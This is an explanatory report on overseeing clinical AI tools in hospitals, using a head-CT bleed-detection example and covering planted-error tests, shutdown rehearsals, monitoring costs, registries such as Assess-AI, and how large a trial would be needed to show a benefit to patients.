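Radiologists may do better in a test session than in their normal work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without it to a hospital's ordinary screening list over nine months. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session and missed 12%. Cancer was much more common in the laboratory session, but the setting also differed in other ways, so the rarity of cancer in ordinary screening may not explain the whole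 gap.

### The airport precedent

Airports test security officers during real work with *threat image projection* software, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the images of about 1–4% of passengers' bags. When officers suspect a threat, they press a button, and the software immediately shows whether it was fictional. The EU requires extra training for officers who score below a threshold.

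Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years. They compared officers' scores for detecting these threats with the results of about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who found more fictional threats also found more real items. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

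The scores could still give false reassurance. Officers found a larger share of the fictional threats than of the real items. Buser and colleagues cite earlier research in which officers thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic. The average score also rose over the four years, perhaps because officers improved or perhaps because they had learned to recognise the images. A hospital that reused the same 50 scans every year would have the same problem.

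Scores reached a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups, after about 100 planted threats per officer. The researchers recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual, and reaching that took more than 200 threats per officer on average. If the example hospital planted ten errors a month among its ten radiologists, each would need more than eight years to see 100. The hospital should therefore use the results to assess the department, not to rank or punish individual radiologists.

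Copying the airport method in live patient care is much harder to justify. Evans and colleagues had ethics approval and the radiologists' written consent, gave the planted cases invented identities, and blocked official reports on them. The radiologists also read screening mammograms in batches, hours or days after the images were taken, so a planted case was unlikely to delay emergency care. A fictional head CT at 3 a.m., however, could delay a real patient's scan or lead a neurosurgeon to search for a nonexistent patient.

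Hiding a correct flag on a real patient's scan would be worse, because it would put that patient at risk for a test. Hospitals should keep planted errors out of emergency worklists and never alter a real patient's results. These limits make the test less realistic, so hospitals should also check a sample of ordinary cases against a reference standard.

### Rehearsing a shutdown

The twice-yearly rehearsal at the example hospital tests whether radiologists can work without flags. To test the whole response, the exercise should start with the alarm. A coordinator arranges an extra radiologist, then sends a test alarm without telling the responders when to expect it. The coordinator records when someone opens the alarm, when a person with authority decides to suspend the tool, when the flags disappear, and when the emergency department learns of the change. If an alarm sent on Friday evening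 goes unread until Monday, the hospital needs a weekend rota.

Permanently withdrawing an AI tool takes more work than staff can see in a four-hour rehearsal. Wang and Wang describe a survey that found a logistical burden on NHS staff after an AI tool for chest X-rays was removed, although only 21.4% of those invited responded. A hospital may also need to export data, settle contracts and retrain staff.

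### What oversight costs

Published figures cover only parts of the cost. At Stanford, auditing two models for fairness and reliability took 115 staff hours over eight to ten months, according to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*.

*Paying for clinical AI* (Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) describes another academic health system, where a ten-person team supported an AI scribe available to more than 2,400 clinicians. The team handled installation, training and troubleshooting, so only part of its cost was for oversight. The paper also cites a health system that ran AI on its own computers, with servers that cost more than $200,000 and staff salaries above $100,000 a year.

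Unnecessary alerts from implanted heart monitors can be expensive. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* estimated that a clinic with 600 patients would spend 956 hours a year on alerts that needed no action, costing about $50,000. With monitors that used AI to reduce these alerts, the estimate fell to 397 hours and $21,000. Each unnecessary alert took about 11 minutes. A false alarm about the head CT tool would take much longer to investigate, but one every two years would be affordable.

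For the example hospital, routine monitoring of the head CT tool might take this much staff time (the times per task are invented):

| Task | Hours a month |
|---|---|
| Re-read 100 random unflagged scans, at 2 minutes each | 3.3 |
| Review 55 disagreements between the tool and the reports, at 5 minutes each | 4.6 |
| Collect the data and update the charts | 2 |
| Hold a one-hour review with three people | 3 |
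| Total | About 13 |

Thirteen hours a month is manageable for one tool, but 20 similar tools would take about 260 hours a month, or more than one and a half full-time posts. These figures exclude software, tests of the oversight and investigations of real faults.

Many evaluations of clinical AI leave out such costs. Wang and Wang cite a review of 117 economic evaluations in which 28% reported implementation costs and 57% reported operating costs. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a 2026 review, found that studies often presented human review as a safeguard but rarely measured the work it involved. Better figures may come from an evaluation of AI for chest imaging in England, where 12 NHS networks have funding to introduce these tools. Its protocol, *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, covers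 the tools' costs.

### Large centres and small hospitals

Large academic centres can build their own monitoring. Vanderbilt University's *Human Centered Design of an Artificial Intelligence Monitoring System* (2025) describes a system with performance dashboards and a page for each model. Its designers refined the system with users. Small hospitals seldom have the staff for this. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 62% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems monitored or evaluated their predictive AI after launch, compared with 38% of independent hospitals. These figures appear to count only hospitals that did so for most or all of their models.

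Money is one reason for the gap. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that local evaluation was more common at hospitals with high operating margins. In a market-research survey of 182 hospital leaders (described by Advisory Board, 2025), large health systems planned to spend a median of 6.8% of their IT quality or safety budgets on AI governance, compared with 2.3% at small hospitals. The survey is weak evidence of actual spending, but it is plausible that large systems spend a larger share.

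A small hospital also has too few cases to detect a change quickly, which money alone cannot fix. The control chart needs about 80 bleeds to detect a doubled miss rate, and a hospital with ten bleeds a month would take about eight months to collect them.

A small hospital can keep a list of its AI tools, check every day that their results arrive, record known misses and give someone authority to switch a tool off. It can also rehearse a shutdown as easily as a large hospital can, but it will usually need outside help with statistical monitoring.

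### Registries, regional services and vendors

The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs Assess-AI, a registry that compares a site's AI results with its radiology reports. A language model extracts the finding from each report, such as whether the radiologist reported a bleed. The site can compare its rate of disagreement with national figures and those of similar sites. According to ACR's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*, the registry covers bleeds inside the skull, and sites can investigate disagreements locally.

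The price is low compared with building a system. ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* lists fees from $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the number of radiologists and imaging locations, plus $500 for organisations new to its registries. The example hospital, with ten radiologists at one site, would pay at most $2,000 plus the $500. It would still need staff to connect the software and investigate disagreements. Few organisations have tested the service at scale. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that four health systems were fully live and dozens more were preparing to join.

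The registry compares the tool's result with the radiologist's report, so a bleed that both the tool and the radiologist missed counts as agreement. The American College of Radiology (ACR), which runs the registry, also represents radiologists, so it has little incentive to emphasise their errors. Blind re-reads by an outside expert would reduce both problems.

A regional service could share a data scientist and expert reviewers among several hospitals. If ten small hospitals used the same tool and each saw ten bleeds a month, their pooled chart would detect a faulty update in about three and a half weeks instead of eight months. But if a scanner fault doubled the miss rate at only one hospital, the pooled rate would rise from 10% to 11%, and the chart might not raise an alarm for a long time, so the service would also have to compare the hospitals with one another.

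Commercial platforms such as FAMOS could offer a similar service, but the FAMOS researchers, some of them company employees, left its costs for future study. Vendors of the AI tools have a stronger conflict of interest, because they could lose sales if the results are poor. They may also charge a lower price in exchange for rights to clinical data, which Natarajan and colleagues count as a hidden cost to the hospital. If a vendor does the monitoring, the hospital or an independent service should still hold the original data and be able to recalculate the results.

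### Too little oversight or too much

Weak oversight can be worse than none if it makes clinicians less careful. In the worked example, radiologists catch six of the ten extra bleeds that the tool misses each month. If assurances that "the AI is monitored" led them to catch only four, they would miss 36 over six months instead of 24.

Heavy oversight also harms patients, although they are harder to identify. The example hospital's radiologists miss two fewer bleeds a month with a sound tool than without one, so a six-month approval delay would lead to 12 extra misses. Using a degraded tool for six months would also lead to 12 more misses than having no tool. A long delay for every tool makes sense only if a large share of them are faulty. A short trial with results hidden, followed by close monitoring in live use, would usually be better.

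Review can also take up the time that a tool was supposed to save. If an AI scribe saves a doctor five minutes per visit and a proper check of the note takes six, the doctor loses a minute. The AHA, a hospital trade body, argues for removing regulatory barriers and aligning AI policies with existing rules to avoid duplication. Its members would bear much of the cost of new requirements, but its concern about duplication is reasonable, because if one committee already reviews the evidence and acts on it, a second review of the same evidence doesn't make patients safer. A hospital can save effort by checking high-risk tools often and low-risk ones rarely, and by dropping checks that fail to detect planted or simulated faults.

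### Whether oversight improves patient outcomes

A monitoring system can catch faults quickly without making patients healthier, for example if staff respond badly to its alarms. Neither the FAMOS study nor the UW Health example compared patients' outcomes with and without oversight.

The closest evidence comes from surgery. *Training and education provided to local change champions within implementation trials*, a systematic review, describes a trial by Duclos and colleagues in which hospitals used control charts to monitor surgical outcomes over two years. Major adverse events within 30 days of surgery fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to control hospitals (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.4), or about nine fewer affected patients per 1,000 operations. Deaths also fell, though the upper limit of its confidence interval was close to no effect.

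This is good evidence that control charts can help patients when surgical teams act on them, but it applies only partly to AI. Surgeons can change their own practice after a bad result, whereas a hospital may have to wait for a vendor to fix its software. The surgical charts also covered all surgical care, while a chart for the head CT tool covers only one step in a patient's care.

A similar trial for clinical AI would have to be large. Suppose each hospital has one serious fault every two years, and good oversight shortens it from six months to six weeks. If each hospital sees 100 patients with bleeds a month, oversight would prevent 18 missed bleeds among 2,400 patients over two years, lowering the overall miss rate from 4% to 3.25%. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 9,700 patients with bleeds in each group, or eight hospitals per group for a year. But those eight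 hospitals would have only about four faults that year, so the result could easily be due to chance. A convincing trial would need many more hospitals or several years.
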